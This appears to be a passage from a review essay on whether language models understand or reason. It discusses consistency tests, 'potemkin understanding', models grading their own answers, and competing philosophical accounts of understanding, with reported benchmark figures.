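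Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, propose a definition that covers the process as well as the result. A system has human-level competence at a task if it meets three conditions:

- it gives the right answer;
- it relies mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant;
- it does so consistently, including on unfamiliar material that would not trouble a competent person.

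The third condition avoids the difficulty with the Moses illusion because it doesn't require a model to handle changes that mislead people. The second condition allows methods that people have never thought of, as long as an expert would accept them afterwards.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied the definition to five fine-tuned models. For comparisons, they reversed questions such as which of two films came out earlier. RoBERTa-large scored 99.4 F1 on the originals and 98.9 on the reversed questions, far better than the RoBERTa model that Asai and Hajishirzi found giving the same answer to both. Much of the difference comes from the training data, which here included questions in both directions. When the reversed questions used words that had not appeared in training, the score fell to 77.2, which shows that the model had learned to handle particular words and had only partly learned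 the idea of a comparison.

They also tested whether models could work out whom a pronoun refers to. One passage quotes a man who had an aunt in Auschwitz. The researchers changed it so that his nephew had the aunt, and asked for the surname of the person with an aunt in Auschwitz. RoBERTa-large's score fell from 92.0 to 70.7 on passages changed in this way, and BERT-large's fell from 86.2 to 50.8.

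The second condition proved hard to check. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used two methods that estimate how much each word influenced an answer. For cases where a model got both versions of a comparison right, they counted how often each method rated the relevant words as more influential. One method gave 34% for RoBERTa-large and 86% for the smallest and worst model, while the other gave 67% and 16%. At least one of the methods must be misleading, so the usefulness of a definition that requires the right information is limited by how well we can tell what information a model used.

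Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, set a different standard. They define memorisation as reproducing text almost exactly, and comprehension as using learned associations that survive rewording. Reasoning, for them, is a search in which a system passes through a series of intermediate states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

where x is the problem and each f is a step. The system chooses each step in the light of the previous state, and stops when it reaches a state that solves the problem. Taking several steps is not enough if their kind and number are fixed in advance.

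By this standard, many multi-hop questions may not test reasoning. The bonobo question always takes the same two steps, and its wording indicates what they are. A model could answer every variant correctly and show only what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension. Dunietz and colleagues use that word for something much more demanding, so two researchers could agree on all the results and still disagree about whether the model comprehends.

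Nwadike and colleagues also say that a model that has seen thousands of similar problems may solve the next one by association, while a model that had seen three would have to reason. That is plausible, but the amount of practice doesn't show which method a model uses, since someone who has solved ten thousand equations may still work through the next one step by step.

They recommend judging models by their written steps as well as their answers. The steps should be valid, and they should be faithful, meaning that changing an important step changes the answer. They concede that written reasoning is often unfaithful, but treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve.

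### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues give the most developed recent version of the argument from inconsistency in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They begin by explaining why exams work for people. An exam includes only a few of the possible questions about a concept, yet a good mark usually means that the student understands it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can reveal the mistake.

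Suppose everyone holds one of three ideas about haiku: the lines must have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, they must have 5, 8 and 5, or any three lines will do. Then asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is enough to tell who understands haiku, because only people with the first idea, the correct one, will say no.

Mancoridis and colleagues write an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 for anything it counts as a valid use and 0 for anything else. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

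if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would. For example, it might accept as haiku only poems that have 5, 7 and 5 syllables and also mention nature. It would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem and so pass the exam, but it would also reject many real haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend. They conclude that a human exam is a valid test of a model if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do.

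To test this, the researchers asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had the models use those concepts. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

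The failure rate was 0.40 both when models had to produce an example and when they had to edit one. When they had to say whether something was an example, they got about 27% of the questions wrong. The failure rate reported for this task is 0.55, which is on a different scale. Guessing would get half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing.

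A model could fail these tasks because it consistently holds one mistaken idea, or because it has no settled idea. To find out which, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate chat whether the result was an example. They doubled the rate of disagreement and called the result incoherence. In another test, after a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them, sometimes with a deliberate mistake. It then graded those answers in a separate chat. The table gives both scores for five of the nine models. The actual rate of disagreement is half of each figure because of the doubling.

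| Model | Incoherence | Disagreement when grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Mancoridis and colleagues regard the 0.62 as a lower bound because the method doesn't count errors when a model wrongly accepts its own bad answers. When a model rejects an answer that it meant to be correct, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and either mistake suggests a misunderstanding.

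But the two columns rank the models very differently, so they can't both measure how well a model grasps concepts in general. A tendency to approve answers could explain some of the high figures in the right column. A model that accepted every answer, including its own deliberate mistakes, would be wrong half the time and score 1. The method also counts a calculation error as a misunderstood concept.

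Mancoridis and colleagues answer two objections. One is that a correct definition isn't enough to show understanding even in a person. They therefore also required a model to judge several examples correctly before counting it as having passed. Models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to answer ten more questions correctly. If that means all ten, the test is severe, since a model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would pass it only 35% of the time.

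The other objection is that people might fail the tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the tasks to people. This is the weakest point in the argument, because the claim is that models fail in ways that people don't. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but could not write one. The definition of a potemkin also doesn't allow for lapses. A person who knows the rule for haiku but miscounts one line gives an answer that differs from f\*, though nobody would say they misunderstand haiku.

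GPT-4o's poem is better evidence than most of the averages, because the model could explain the scheme and recognise its own mistake but still chose the wrong word. This could still be a failure of performance rather than understanding, since a model that must choose each word as it writes may fail to apply a rule that it can apply when judging a finished poem.

### Models that agree with themselves

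*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that consistency is evidence of understanding, even if inconsistency is evidence against it. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In each test, a model produced something with a given property and then judged whether it had that property. For example, a model changed a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer its own question. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line of a football pitch, listed its attributes, and then denied that they all applied.

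The researchers compared these results with a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' medical exam scores. They estimated that a model whose agreement score is 0.1 higher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, has about 12% higher odds of repeating a given mistake.

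That estimate rests on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, mistakes were not more common on the concepts it applied most consistently. The link also weakened considerably when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests, in which a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves of whatever it reads will often agree with itself and may also accept an answer with a dangerous omission.

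The study illustrates that a model can apply a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, but it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Agreement between a model's answers suggests that it has some stable way of producing them, which may or may not be correct.

### Views that consistency could not change

Researchers disagree about both what understanding is and what models do. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) reports that specialists in language processing surveyed in 2022 were almost evenly divided on whether models could understand language. Better consistency tests could settle part of this disagreement, but some positions don't depend on how a model answers.

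The best-known argument that text alone cannot teach meaning is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper defines meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them. It argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it has no access to those intentions or the world they concern. If this is right, such a system would lack understanding in this sense whether it answered every variant of every question correctly or failed them all.

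Bowman accepts the argument on that definition but objects to how others use it. No prediction about text-only tasks follows from the argument, so it can't explain why a model fails a contrast set, and such failures don't support it. It also doesn't apply directly to models trained on images as well as text.

Another such view is that understanding requires consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) discusses whether a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience would understand. No test of behaviour could change the view that it wouldn't, because the being would pass every test.

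Other definitions make consistency central. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to answer questions about it satisfactorily. A tester can't ask every question, so they have to take a sample and estimate the rest, and an altered question is another item in that sample. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take the pragmatic view that we say other people understand because this helps us predict what they will do. On that view, inconsistent answers matter a great deal, because assuming that a model understands a passage is no longer useful if the assumption keeps leading to wrong predictions.

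Mitchell and Krakauer's account lies in between. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the view that understanding is causal knowledge about concepts, which are mental models of the world and of oneself. On this view, inconsistent answers are indirect evidence about understanding, since a reader with a good mental model of a situation should be able to answer many questions about it. Experiments that change a language model's internal computation, such as replacing its representation of Texas with that of California, come closer to testing for causal knowledge.

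### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"The model does not understand the steps" can mean three different things, and the same low score can seem to support each of them.

| Conclusion | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not reason in steps | Correct answers mostly disappear when shortcuts no longer work | Many correct answers to questions that no known shortcut can solve |
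| It reasons unreliably | It gets similar questions right on some occasions and wrong on others | Failures that all involve the same kind of step |
| It reasons within a limited scope | It does well on some kinds of step and badly on others, however often one asks | Failures spread evenly over every kind |

Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model fits the first description by design, because it could never carry a name from one paragraph to another.

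The third description better fits RoBERTa-large's comparisons. The model reversed its answer almost perfectly for words it had seen in training but did much worse with new ones. The third description also fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall of linked facts without written steps, which usually worked when the link was a country but rarely when it was a year. The second description fits Gemma 3 on altered logic problems, where its average score hardly changed but many individual answers switched between right and wrong.

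Average accuracy can't distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time on every kind of step from one that is always right on four kinds out of five and always wrong on the fifth, because both score 80%. Asking each question three times and taking the most common answer would raise the first model's score to about 90% if its errors were independent, but the second would stay at 80% unless it learned the missing kind of step. Until then, anyone who knew which kind was missing could still rely on the second model for the other four.
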